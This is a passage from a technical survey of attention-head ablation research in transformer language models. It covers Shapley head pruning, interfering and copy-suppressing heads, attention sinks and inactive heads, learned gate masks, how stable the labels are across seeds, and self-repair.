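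Davidson and colleagues also found that the heads identified with instructions were more useful for learning from examples than the heads identified with examples were for following instructions. This suggests that destroying instruction-following should harm learning from examples more than the reverse. On the singular-to-plural task, however, destroying instruction-following left learning from examples at 92%, while destroying learning from examples left instruction-following at only 21%. The two findings need not conflict, because one task is weak evidence of a general asymmetry, and Davidson and colleagues scored heads by restoring them one at a time instead of removing them in groups.

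Neither experiment shows what any of these heads computes. A head needed only for learning from examples might copy earlier answers, compare each question with its answer, or carry a summary of the task to the last word of the prompt. The gates would look the same in all three cases. Attention patterns give a partial answer for the two most important maths heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Bair and colleagues note that Nikankin and colleagues had already found that one of these heads tends to attend to the first number in an arithmetic expression and the other to the second.

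## Interfering heads: why removing a part can improve performance

When a multilingual model of fixed size learns more languages, its performance in each of them eventually gets worse. The usual explanation is that the languages compete for limited capacity, and the usual remedy is a bigger model. In *Shapley Head Pruning*, Held and Yang (2022) suspected a different cause, that some heads specialise in one language and add noise when the model processes another. If so, deleting those heads should improve performance in the other languages without retraining. To distinguish harmful heads from helpful ones, Held and Yang scored each head by its Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a team's earnings among its members.

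### The Shapley value of a head

Suppose that all heads start off and come on one at a time in a random order. A head's Shapley value is the change in performance when its turn comes, averaged over all possible orders:

$$\varphi_h=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[P(S\cup\{h\})-P(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the number of heads, and $S$ is the set of heads already on when $h$ joins them. The expression in brackets is the ablation effect with its sign reversed, so a positive Shapley value means the head helps.

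In the four-head model, whichever of A and B is turned on first adds 10 points and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 5. C lowers the score by 1 point if it is turned on before E. If it is turned on after E, it also removes the 4-point loss that E causes, for a net gain of 3. C's value is the average of these two effects, 1. E lowers the score by 4 points if it is turned on before C and has no effect if it is turned on after, so its value is −2. The four values add up to 9, the score of the whole model. Shapley values always add up to the difference between the scores with all heads on and with all heads off.

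These values match the averages that gave every other head an even chance of being on, but with the signs reversed. In most larger models the two kinds of average differ, because a random order gives each size of background the same total weight. In a model with 144 heads, backgrounds of five heads together count as much as backgrounds of 72, although the model can do almost nothing with only five heads. Held and Yang therefore stopped removing heads in each order once fewer than half remained. In the four-head model, this would change the values to about 1.7 for A and B, 2.3 for C and −0.7 for E. These are closer to the results of single-head ablation in the intact model, but E's value is still negative.

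An exact calculation for $N$ heads needs $2^N$ evaluations, so Held and Yang sampled random orders and put confidence bounds around each head's average. They stopped sampling a head once its lower bound was above zero, and they pruned the heads whose upper bound was below zero. By their formula, a head that lowers performance by one percentage point qualifies for removal only after more than 1,000 samples, even if all the samples agree. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) reuses the method but stops sampling a head once the sign of its average is clear, whether positive or negative.

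A negative Shapley value doesn't guarantee that removing the head will help. In the four-head model the rule would remove only E, and the score would stay at 9 because C already cancels E's harm. The pruned model therefore needs a separate test.

### Heads that interfere between languages

Held and Yang ran that test on XLM-R Base, a multilingual model with 144 heads, which they had fine-tuned on English alone. In one task, XNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, in 15 languages. In the other, it labels words by part of speech in 13 languages. For each language, they computed the Shapley values from accuracy on 512 examples and tested the pruned model on different ones.

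On XNLI, removing four to nine heads raised accuracy in all 15 languages, by an average of 1.59 points, and 12 of the gains were statistically significant. Chinese gained the most (73.5% to 77.2%) and Swahili the least (63.4% to 63.8%). Removing the same number of heads at random lowered accuracy in every language except Swahili.

The fifth head in layer six fits the original suspicion well. It has a positive value for Swahili and a strongly negative one for the other 14 languages. In one Swahili example, it links the matching endings of two forms of "I live". Its benefit to Swahili seems small, though. When Held and Yang removed the heads they had chosen using English, including this one, Swahili accuracy fell only from 63.4% to 63.3%.

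Other results suggest that interference between languages is only part of the explanation. English gained a point, even though the fine-tuning data was in English. Choosing heads using English also helped most other languages about as much as choosing them for each language separately, and German and Urdu did better with the English selection than with their own.

On the part-of-speech task, seven languages had no heads that met the rule. The other six improved, and accuracy in Chinese rose from 50.2% to 62.6% after 18 heads were removed. This 12.4-point rise is the "24.7%" gain in the paper's abstract, which is a relative figure. But removing 18 random heads raised Chinese accuracy to 55.3% on average, so about two-fifths of the gain did not depend on which heads were removed. The other five languages gained an average of 1.6 points.

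### Removing up to three heads

Nguyen and colleagues looked for harmful heads without assuming what causes the interference. They tested three models of about 3 billion parameters on four tasks. For each model and task, they zeroed each head in turn on a discovery set and kept the ten heads whose removal improved performance most. They then tried all 165 pairs and triples of those ten, and tested the best set of one, two or three heads on separate questions.

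All twelve choices improved accuracy. The table gives the gains in percentage points. The last column is a rough standard error, calculated as if the intact and ablated models had answered different questions.

| Task | Test questions | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1,000 | +13.10 | +1.40 | +6.30 | 1.3–2.0 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 3,270 | +2.35 | +2.14 | +2.54 | 0.9–1.0 |
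| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 10,042 | +1.29 | +1.63 | +2.14 | 0.6 |
| MBPP (code) | 500 | +1.60 | +1.80 | +5.20 | 3.1–3.2 |

SmolLM3's rise in arithmetic from 70.4% to 83.5% is seven times its standard error and can't plausibly be chance. The smallest gain in the table, 1.29 points on HellaSwag, is also fairly secure because that test has 10,042 questions. The MBPP gains of 1.60 and 1.80 points, and even the one of 5.20, could be chance. Eight of the twelve gains are more than twice their standard error.

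The last column probably overstates the uncertainty, since both versions of a model answered the same questions. The size of the overstatement depends on how many answers changed, but the results table gives only the net change. For SmolLM3 on MBPP, that is a gain of eight problems. Luck would be an unlikely explanation if the ablated model solved eight new problems and lost none, but a gain of eight would be unremarkable if it solved 30 new ones and lost 22.

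The search can also miss helpful removals, such as removing C and E together in the four-head model. Removing C alone lowers performance by 3 points, so in a model with hundreds of heads C would never reach the top ten, and the search would not test the pair. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they don't know how stable their selections would be with a different discovery set.

### When more removal brings collapse

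Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, removed far more heads and chose them less directly. They studied how StarCoder2, a family of code models, completes Java programs. First they trained a separate classifier to predict from the attention patterns of all the heads whether the model's next token would be correct. The classifier was right 55% to 70% of the time, depending on the task. They then computed SHAP values, which apply the Shapley idea to a classifier's inputs.

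These values are easy to confuse with those of Held and Yang. A high SHAP value here means that a head's attention pattern is a sign of a correct answer, whether or not the head contributes to that answer.

Katzy and colleagues zeroed growing numbers of heads and tested the model on 1,000 predictions that it had originally got right and 1,000 that it had got wrong. Zeroing a few heads with extreme SHAP values increased the number of right answers. The largest gain was 271, for the 15-billion-parameter model on predicting the end of a line. Once enough of these heads were zeroed, the model got all 2,000 predictions wrong. In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 720 heads, this happened on the end-of-line task after zeroing the 400 heads with the most positive values or the 200 with the most negative. When random heads were zeroed instead, performance declined gradually.

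Removing heads at both extremes of SHAP value improved performance, so the sign of the value evidently can't be used to tell whether a head is facilitating or interfering. The net gain of 271 correct predictions out of 2,000, or 13.6%, also needs careful interpretation because half of the original predictions were wrong by design. Suppose the removal corrected 300 of the 1,000 wrong answers and spoiled 29 of the 1,000 right ones. At the same rates, a model that is normally right 80% of the time would gain only 3.7 percentage points.

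If the right answer in the end-of-line task is always a line ending, any removal that makes the model end lines more often will look like an improvement. Testing the same removals where the line should continue would show whether the model had become better at judging where lines end.

Katzy and colleagues conjecture that several circuits compete to produce the answer, that removing a few heads settles the competition, and that performance collapses when the last working circuit breaks.

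### How training can produce a harmful head

Training can leave harmful heads in place, even though gradient descent could have shrunk their outputs to zero. Nguyen and colleagues proved that, in a small attention model, training can reach the best possible overall result and still produce a head whose removal improves one task.

Their model trains on two tasks in equal proportion. The inputs are built from three numbers, U, V and W, each of which is +1 or −1 at random:

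- In task A the model receives (U, V, 0), and the right answer is $bV$.
- In task B it receives (U, 0, W), and the right answer is $aU+cW$.

U is a distraction in task A but part of the answer in task B. The model's prediction works out as a weighted sum, $w_UU+w_VV+w_WW$, and its average squared errors on the two tasks are

$$R_A=w_U^2+(w_V-b)^2,\qquad R_B=(w_U-a)^2+(w_W-c)^2$$

Training minimises the two errors together. It can set $w_V=b$ and $w_W=c$ without any conflict. For U, task A requires a weight of 0 and task B a weight of $a$, and the sum $w_U^2+(w_U-a)^2$ is lowest halfway between them, at $a/2$. With $a=2$, the trained model gives U a weight of 1. Suppose that one head supplies this weight and nothing else:

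| Model | Weight on U | Error on task A | Error on task B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Without the head that carries U | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Removing the head makes performance perfect on task A and four times worse on task B. The head is therefore interfering for task A and facilitating for task B under the performance-based definition. Training worked correctly, because the trained model has the lowest total error that these weights allow.

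The argument depends on U having its own head. The model has three heads, and each weight is the sum of their contributions. If each head supplied a third of every weight, removing one would also remove part of the useful signal. With $b=3$, for example, the error on task A would rise from 1 to about 1.44.

Nguyen and colleagues show that training from very small random starting values puts nearly all of each weight in one head. A head's contribution to a weight is roughly the product of four trained numbers, one each from its query, key, value and output matrices. Each number grows at a rate set by the product of the other three, so growth is extremely slow at first and then very fast. In a simplified case where all four numbers equal $u$ and the error signal is constant, $u$ grows at the rate $u^3$. A head that starts at 0.02 takes off after 1,250 units of time, while one that starts at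 0.01 would need 5,000. When the first head takes off, the second has only reached about 0.012. The first head then supplies the whole weight, which removes the error signal that would have made the second head grow.

Each head has a one-in-three chance of winning each of U, V and W, and the three outcomes are independent. The theorem covers the case in which the head that wins U wins neither V nor W, which has probability $(2/3)^2=4/9$. This condition is stricter than necessary for task A. If U and W share a head and V is in another, removing the shared head still reduces the error on task A to zero, because task A doesn't use W, but it raises the error on task B to $4+c^2$. Removing the head that wins U therefore always improves performance on task A when U and V are in different heads, which has probability 2/3.

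Nguyen and colleagues say they don't claim that this mechanism explains the gains in the three language models. The small model receives its features ready-made and can't combine them. It also can't adjust its weight on U to the task, although the zero in the input identifies the task. A language model can often infer the kind of task from the prompt, so it could use a feature in one context and ignore it in another, without needing a compromise. The theorem does predict that a removal that helps one task will hurt some other task in the training mix, and this can be tested.

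### Heads that lower the score of the right answer

Some interfering heads have a known function. Wang and colleagues looked for heads with a direct effect on the output in the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small. For each head, they replaced only the signal that reaches the final scores without passing through other heads with the head's signal from a sentence containing three unrelated names. This raised the logit difference for two heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (numbered by layer and position), which are the name-suppressing heads mentioned earlier, known as negative name movers. When the researchers reversed the sign of these heads' output and repeated the copying test, the original name was among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

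Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help the model "hedge". Confident mistakes lower log-likelihood severely, so hedging can improve the average even if the model is usually right. Suppose the name a model copies is right nine times out of ten. If the model always gives that name a probability of 0.99 and the only alternative 0.01, its average log-likelihood is −0.47. If it lowers the name's probability to 0.9, the average improves to −0.33, although the right answer gets a lower probability in nine cases out of ten. In the indirect-object task the copied name is always right, so hedging only worsens performance.

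McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, studied head 10.7 (L10H7 in their notation) on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers tend to predict "love", because the word has just appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression. When they deleted everything else the head does, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

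On web text the head is useful. Removing its direct effect on the output by mean ablation lowered the average log-likelihood by 0.0102 per token, which is equivalent to cutting the probability of each right token by about 1% of its value. L10H7 also makes the model less overconfident, while most other heads make it more so. (One sentence of the paper says that removing the head makes the model underconfident, which is the reverse of what its measurements imply.)

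Copy suppression also explains a second apparent case of interference. Some heads lower the score of the token that would continue a repeated sequence, which hurts performance in a test made of repeated random tokens, where that token is the correct answer. McDougall and colleagues found that heads that do this strongly also tend to suppress the right name in the indirect-object task. Researchers who used only one of the two tests might have thought the behaviour was specific to it.

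It is still unclear why such heads form. They may reduce overconfidence in general, or they may correct crude copying by earlier layers. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes small list-sorting models in which a copy-suppressing head works alongside the main copying head rather than after it. The suppressing head can't react to the copying head's output, so it doesn't fit the correction explanation. It seems to fine-tune the combined result. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in larger language models (Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters). On the indirect-object task, they saw no division in these models between heads that raise the right name and heads that lower it.

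A head that suppresses names can also be facilitating on the same task if it suppresses the wrong name. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed such a head through the training of Pythia, a family of models with publicly saved checkpoints. Early in training, these models do worse than chance on the indirect-object task. After 2,000 of 143,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name in only 31.7% of prompts, even though its predictions of ordinary text were steadily improving.

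At the early checkpoint, the model preferred the wrong name partly because a group of heads copied the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. Dahiya and Blondin replaced these heads' outputs with their average over prompts in which no name was repeated. This raised the logit difference by 0.80, about as much as the model's average preference for the wrong name (0.75). In the fully trained model, another head counteracts the copying heads by lowering the repeated name's logit. At the early checkpoint, that head was barely functioning, with less than 1% of its attention on the repeated mention. Inserting its final weights into the early checkpoints of three models produced 35% to 68% of the improvement that the rest of training would bring.

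### Harmful to a task, useful to the model

L10H7 can have any of the three roles, depending on the test. The first row of the table uses an assumed margin of one percentage point. GPT-2 small already ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences, so no removal could raise that figure by more than 0.7 points, which is less than the margin.

| Test | Effect of removing L10H7's contribution | Role |
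|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects, share of sentences with the right name ahead | at most +0.7 points | irrelevant or facilitating |
| Indirect objects, logit difference | positive | interfering |
| Web text, log-likelihood per token | −0.0102 | facilitating |

The numbers in the first row alone don't rule out a facilitating role. But McDougall and colleagues note that the head doesn't suppress the correct name enough to change the model's prediction, so "irrelevant" is the likely label.

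Even the result on web text averages over very different cases. L10H7 hurts the prediction at almost as many positions as it helps, and about half of its total benefit comes from 5% of positions. Two other heads in GPT-2 small, L8H10 and L9H5, directly hurt the prediction at most positions but still help on average. A small sample of text could easily make any of these heads look interfering.

Finding that a head interferes with a task is therefore a good reason to remove it from a model that will only do that task, provided the test used the same background, but a poor reason to remove it from a general-purpose model. The next step for the heads that Nguyen and colleagues removed from SmolLM3 would be to measure log-likelihood on ordinary text and accuracy on unrelated tasks. Lower accuracy on another task would fit the compromise in their theorem, and more overconfident predictions on ordinary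 text would suggest hedging. If nothing got worse, the heads might be a flaw that training had failed to remove.

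## Irrelevant heads: inactive, redundant or not tested hard enough

In a typical fit, Nam and colleagues found that almost two-thirds of heads were irrelevant to syntax and to commonsense questions. The label leaves open why those heads made so little difference. There are at least four possible reasons, and each calls for a different test:

| Reason | Test | Telltale result |
|---|---|---|
| The head outputs almost nothing on these inputs | Measure the size of its output | Close to zero on nearly every input |
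| Another head can do the same work | Remove both heads together | More damage than the two separate effects add up to |
| Help and harm cancel across inputs | Look at each example separately | Clear changes in both directions |
| The test is too small | Compare a confidence interval with a stated margin | The interval extends beyond the margin |

### Heads that output almost nothing

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so it can't attend to nothing. Many heads instead put most of their weight on one uninformative token, usually the first in the text. Researchers call this token an attention sink. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, so is the head's output.

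Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, produced this behaviour in a one-layer transformer with a single head. In their artificial text, the next character usually depends only on the current one, which the feed-forward part can learn. After any of three trigger characters, the next character repeats the one before the trigger, which requires the attention head. The trained head attends to the preceding character at triggers and to the first token everywhere else. According to their analysis, attention to the first token shrinks its value vector during training, which in turn increases attention to it. When they replaced softmax with a function that allows all the weights to be zero, no sink formed.

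On Wikipedia text, head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B attends mostly to the first token, which acts as an attention sink, and zeroing the head hardly changes the loss. On computer code from GitHub, the head attends elsewhere, and zeroing it makes predictions much worse. A head can therefore be inactive on one kind of text and facilitating on another.

A sink in the attention weights doesn't prove that a head is inactive, because the sink's value vector may be large. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, work out how small it has to be. Suppose that a head puts at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention on the sink, that its output is no longer than $\delta$, and that no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. The sink's value vector $v_s$ must then satisfy

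$$\lVert v_s\rVert\le\frac{\delta+\varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If a head puts 95% of its attention on the sink, its longest value vector has length 1 and its output has length at most 0.05, then the sink's value vector can't be longer than about 0.11. If the sink's value vector is much longer than that, the head adds nearly the same sizeable vector at every position. Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in a large vision transformer. Zeroing the small value vectors hardly changed the model's final representations, but removing the contribution of the large ones did change them.

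In language models too, the size of a head's output is a better sign of inactivity than its attention to the first token. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve scores for inactivity in 14 models by zeroing the heads that each score marked as inactive on each input and measuring accuracy on MMLU. When the score was attention to the first token, an average of 4.6% of heads could be zeroed while keeping accuracy within 1% of the intact model's. Using the best of the other eleven scores for each model raised the average to 12.2%. Part of that gap comes from picking the best of eleven scores on the same test, but one score, the length of a head's output relative to its layer's average, performed best in 8 of the 14 models.

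A threshold for relative output length also transfers better between datasets than one for first-token attention. Marking 15% of heads in one model as inactive required a first-token attention threshold of 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. For relative output length, the thresholds were 0.457 and 0.435.

The zeroed heads changed from input to input, so the 12.2% does not identify a fixed set of heads to delete. A head with a small output can also still matter. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured outputs before the output projection, which can lengthen a short vector, and later layers can be sensitive to small changes, so ablation is still necessary to establish that a head is irrelevant.

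Ablations of heads with strong sinks have given mixed results. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, removed heads one at a time from three language models and found that removing those with the strongest sinks barely affected MMLU accuracy. Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, did the same in a model that processes video, audio and text, and tested whether it reported sights or sounds that weren't there. Two of its heads put 76% and 78% of their attention on sinks. Removing one raised accuracy by 0.9 and 0.5 points on the two halves of the test, and removing the other lowered it by 3.4 and 0.5 points. These examples come from a scan of many heads, so chance may have exaggerated the effects, but they don't support treating every sink head as idle.

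### Heads with substitutes

If a head has a sizeable output but no effect when removed alone, another head may be substituting for it, as B does for A in the four-head model. Removing both heads together would reveal the substitution.

Joint damage smaller than the sum of the separate effects points instead to an AND relation. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports separate tests that removed five induction heads, the other heads in their connected group, and the whole group. In four models, the damage from removing each part separately added up to well over the damage from removing the whole group.

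Finding that heads have similar outputs is weaker evidence of redundancy than testing what happens when they are removed together. *MJev-Spatial* (2026) describes a model for spatial questions in which several heads score the candidate answers. Their scores follow nearly the same pattern, with average cosine similarities above 0.99 (1 would mean identical patterns), but removing heads one at a time still changed some answers.

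The amount of redundancy varies between models. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that changed when the heads were removed together had stayed the same when each head was removed on its own. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* reports only 35.3% for PaliGemma 3B, where one head produced 60.3% of the group's effect.

Larger models may seem more redundant simply because they have more heads. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how two Pythia models distinguish the meanings of words such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They zeroed the query and key matrices of selected heads, which makes each head spread its attention evenly over the text so far. The damage was about 30 times as large in the 14-million-parameter model as in the 410-million-parameter one. Rivière and Trott suggest that heads in the larger model may overlap in function.

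But the larger model has 16 times as many heads. If the heads in each model divided the work equally, without overlap, each head in the larger model would matter a sixteenth as much. Overlap would then have to explain only the remaining factor of about two. Removing progressively larger groups of heads would help to distinguish overlap from divided work, because the damage would exceed the sum of the heads' individual effects only if the heads can substitute for one another.

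### Effects that cancel, and effects too small to see

If a head helps on some inputs and hurts on others, and these effects cancel, ablating it has an average effect of zero, just like ablating a head that does nothing. The average absolute change distinguishes the two, because it is zero only for the head that does nothing.

To show that a head has two distinct effects, the experimenter needs to choose groups of prompts in advance, such as Guo and colleagues' Wikipedia and GitHub texts, or check on new prompts that the head helps the same kinds of prompt. Sorting the prompts afterwards by whether the head helped or harmed them isn't enough, because any mixed results can be sorted that way.

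A stricter definition of irrelevance can also count changes to individual predictions. *MJev-Spatial* sets three conditions before testing. Removing a head may change the score by at most 0.5 points on each benchmark (or the error in estimating lengths by at most 1%). Removing it may change at most 1% of predictions in each group of tasks, and the head may supply at most 1% of the total response. The limit on changed predictions excludes heads whose helpful and harmful effects cancel in the score. None of the heads met all three conditions.

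A small test can also hide a consistent effect. When Michel, Levy and Neubig reported in 2019 that most single removals made no significant difference, this meant that they couldn't rule out zero. To call a head irrelevant, one has to rule out effects larger than the margin. If removing a head corrects $f$ answers out of $n$ and spoils $s$, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy is

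$$\frac{f-s}{n}\pm\frac{1.96\sqrt{f+s}}{n}$$

Suppose the margin is one percentage point. On 500 questions, ten corrected and ten spoiled answers give an effect of 0 ± 1.75 points, so the head might still be facilitating or interfering. On 5,000 questions, 100 of each give 0 ± 0.55 points, an interval that lies within the margin.

Heads that seem irrelevant when tested individually may not be safe to remove together. If 100 heads each contribute 0.4 points and their effects are additive, removing them all lowers the score by 40 points.

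### One set of on/off gates

Learned gates can find a large set of heads that a model can lose all at once. In 2019, Voita and colleagues trained a gate for each of the 48 encoder heads of a translation model. During training each gate took random values, including exactly 0 and exactly 1, and the optimiser adjusted the odds. The loss was

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{translation}}+\lambda\sum_i\bigl(1-P(g_i=0)\bigr)$$

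The sum is the expected number of heads that are on, so a positive λ here favours switching heads off. Removing 38 heads lowered the English–Russian score by only 0.15 points on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of translation quality. Heads with recognisable functions, such as attending to the neighbouring word, tended to be removed last.

Voita and colleagues kept the decoder's weights fixed so that it couldn't compensate for the pruned heads, but they retrained the encoder, so its remaining heads could adapt. Their result shows that a retrained model can work with only ten encoder heads, not that the other 38 were irrelevant in the original model.

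In October 2026, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro avoided this problem in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* by freezing all the model's weights. Each gate is on if $\sigma(g)>0.5$ and off otherwise. An on/off switch gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so they run the model with the switch but compute the gradients as if the gate were the smooth function $\sigma(g)$. The loss is

$$\mathcal L=\max\bigl(0,\;\mathcal L_{\text{gated}}-\mathcal L_{\text{orig}}-\log r\bigr)+\lambda\sum_{\ell,h}\sigma(g_{\ell,h})$$

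$\mathcal L_{\text{gated}}$ and $\mathcal L_{\text{orig}}$ are the average negative log-likelihoods per token with and without the gates. The exponential of either average is the perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. A model that chose evenly among ten tokens every time would have a perplexity of 10. $r$ is the largest permitted ratio of the perplexity with the gates to the perplexity without them. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro set $r$ to 1, which penalizes any increase in perplexity, and set λ to 0.0001.

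They fitted the gates on one part of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured perplexity on another. For comparison, they removed the same number of heads at random five times and averaged the results:

| Model | Heads kept | Intact | Chosen heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 471 of 1,200 | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 628 of 1,024 | 7.56 | 7.32 | 18.30 |
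| Pythia-6.9B | 650 of 1,024 | 6.90 | 6.73 | 17.20 |

The random removals show that these models can't lose just any 40% or 60% of their heads.

If all 729 heads removed from GPT-2-XL had been irrelevant, its perplexity would have stayed near 10.08. It improved instead, which suggests that some of the heads were interfering with the prediction of Wikipedia text. We can't tell which ones from the mask (the set of on/off gates), because the same pressure towards 0 switches off interfering heads, irrelevant heads and substitutes. Chen and colleagues proved that the smallest circuit that preserves performance needs only one connection from each OR relation.

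The mask may remove some helpful heads. Once the gated model performs better than the intact one, the first term of the loss is zero, so the optimiser can switch off more heads even if this loses some of the improvement. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro limit this by keeping the mask with the lowest perplexity ratio in any training batch, but with only eight sequences per batch, that choice depends partly on chance. Refitting the mask with pressure on the gates towards 1, as in causal head gating, would help separate the interfering heads from the rest.

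### Irrelevant to one task, needed for another

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also tested whether the pruned models could still reproduce their training data. They prompted each model with the first 16 tokens of a passage, took the most probable token at every step, and counted the passages whose next 16 tokens the model reproduced exactly. GPT-2-XL reproduced 5,590 passages intact and 315 without the 729 heads. With 50-token prompts and continuations, the count fell from 4,800 to 1,103. The heads that the model could do without when predicting Wikipedia text therefore facilitated verbatim recall as a group.

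This doesn't make them memory heads. Exact recall is a fragile measure, because a single different token makes a passage count as a failure. If each token had an independent 84% chance of staying the same, only about 6% of the 16-token continuations would survive, which is roughly the share observed. The intact model had also reproduced every passage in the set, so the count could only fall. Random removal reduced it further, to 140, but it left the model with a perplexity of 146.82, and a model that impaired can hardly reproduce any text.

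There is some evidence that pruning affects memorisation in particular. In GPT-2-XL, it cut the average gap between the scores of the two most probable tokens from 7.68 to 3.86 on memorised passages, and only from 2.02 to 1.76 on others. But the gaps on memorised passages were much larger to begin with, so they could shrink more. A comparison with passages that are equally predictable but not memorised would settle this, but Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro leave it to future work.

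They also fitted gates on LAMBADA, where the model has to predict the last word of a passage from its wider context. GPT-2-XL then kept 642 heads, and its accuracy barely changed (from 61.3% to 61.5%). The sets of heads removed on WikiText and LAMBADA must differ because they have different sizes (729 and 558). At least 87 heads must be in both sets, and two random sets of these sizes would share about 339. The actual overlap would show how far the two tasks differ if we also knew how much the set changes between seeds on a single task. Testing the WikiText mask on LAMBADA would be a more direct comparison.

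Sok and colleagues ran a test of this kind across tasks. They ranked heads by their attention to the first token when the model was about to answer MMLU questions. In Qwen3-4B, pruning the top-ranked heads at a ratio of 12.5% lowered MMLU accuracy only from 70.1% to 69.0%, but GSM8K accuracy fell from 86.1% to 31.7%. Some of these heads may be inactive before a one-letter answer and active during a long calculation. Or they may contribute a little to every token, so that the errors caused by pruning them build up over a written solution. Measuring the heads' output on GSM8K would help distinguish these explanations. In Gemma-3-12B, the same procedure lowered GSM8K accuracy much less, from 71.5% to 66.7%.

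## Roles that change with the other heads and with the kind of ablation

A head's role can also change when the model and the task stay the same. Nam and colleagues fitted their gates with ten seeds for each model and task, and 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one seed. Each fit can leave a different set of other heads on, so a head's label partly depends on which others remain. Removing one head from the intact model avoids this problem, but later components respond to the removal, and their response depends on what replaces the head's output.

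### How stable are the gate labels?

A high "at least once" figure is unsurprising over ten runs. If each seed labelled a random 25.6% of heads as facilitating for syntax, a head would have a 95% chance ($1-0.744^{10}$) of getting that label at least once and almost no chance of getting it every time. The table compares this random baseline with the results for the four Llama models.

| Task | Facilitating in a typical run | At least once, by chance | At least once, observed | All ten runs, by chance | All ten runs, observed |
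|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 25.6% | 95% | 68–73% | 0.0001% | 0.7–1.5% |
| Commonsense | 27.4% | 96% | 57–75% | 0.0002% | 3.0–18.7% |
| Mathematics | 52.6% | 99.9% | 74–81% | 0.2% | 18.3–38.3% |

The labels are partly stable. About 30% of heads were never facilitating for syntax, compared with 5% expected by chance, and about 1% were always facilitating, compared with almost none expected by chance.

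The remaining 69% of heads, averaged over the four models, were facilitating for syntax in some runs but not in others. Given the overall rate of 25.6%, these heads must have been facilitating in about 35% of runs on average. For mathematics, the group is smaller, at 50% of heads, and these were facilitating in about half of the runs on average. A single fit is therefore weak evidence of the role of a head in this group.

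Interference is even less stable. For syntax, 51% to 59% of heads were interfering at least once, but no more than 0.2% were interfering in all ten runs. In every model, the shares of heads that were facilitating at least once and interfering at least once add up to more than 100%, so at least 19% to 29% of heads, depending on the model, must have had both labels. Apart from the rare heads that scored high on both in a single run, these heads helped in one run and did harm in another.

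### Several circuits or poor fits?

Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sub-circuits, each sufficient for the task, and that a head's function depends on which other heads are active. They describe these sub-circuits as having low overlap, which may be right for syntax but doesn't fit mathematics. The seed figures allow a rough check, because a head that is facilitating in $k$ of the ten runs is shared by $k(k-1)/2$ of the 45 pairs of runs. On average, two runs must share at least 32% of their facilitating heads for syntax and at least 74% for mathematics, compared with 26% and 53% by chance.

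A model is likely to have several sufficient circuits if some of its heads can replace one another. If it had ten independent pairs like A and B in the four-head example, it would have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, equally small circuits, and ten seeds would sample only a few of them.

A less interesting explanation, which Nam and colleagues don't test, is that gradient descent on hundreds of gates can stop at different local optima, settings that no small adjustment improves. Some may be worse than others, as when a fit of the four-head model stalls with C and E both on. The two explanations partly overlap, since every sufficient circuit may also be a local optimum, but they differ on whether the endpoints are equally good.

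To test this, one could round each seed's gates to on or off and compare the log-likelihoods on new prompts. Similar values would suggest that several circuits work about equally well. If some seeds did clearly worse, continuing their fits from the best seed's gates would show whether the differences in labels disappear. If heads A and B can substitute for each other, A should tend to be labelled facilitating when B is not, provided the fit is under pressure to remove heads. Removing both heads together could then confirm the substitution. Heads whose benefit is close to the cut-off set by λ would also change labels, but without a partner whose label changes in the opposite direction.

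A different search method provides some evidence that the same behaviour can have several circuits. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M prompts containing 200 symbols, each a B or a C, and measured its preference between two answer words. The preference shifted when the number of Bs rose from 50 to 150, and they used a greedy search to find a small set of heads responsible for the shift. With the symbols in random order, the search chose about seven heads. The two least similar of three such sets had only five heads in common out of nine. Even so, zeroing the chosen heads removed a similar share of the shift in each of five runs, with a mean of 87% and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Different sets appear to be almost equally good here, but a result from seven heads in one small model can't show whether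 the same holds for gates on hundreds of heads.

### Self-repair

Researchers speak of self-repair when later components respond to an ablation in a way that offsets part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it by comparing two quantities. A head's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the right token, without help from any later component. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when the model runs with the head ablated. Self-repair is the difference:

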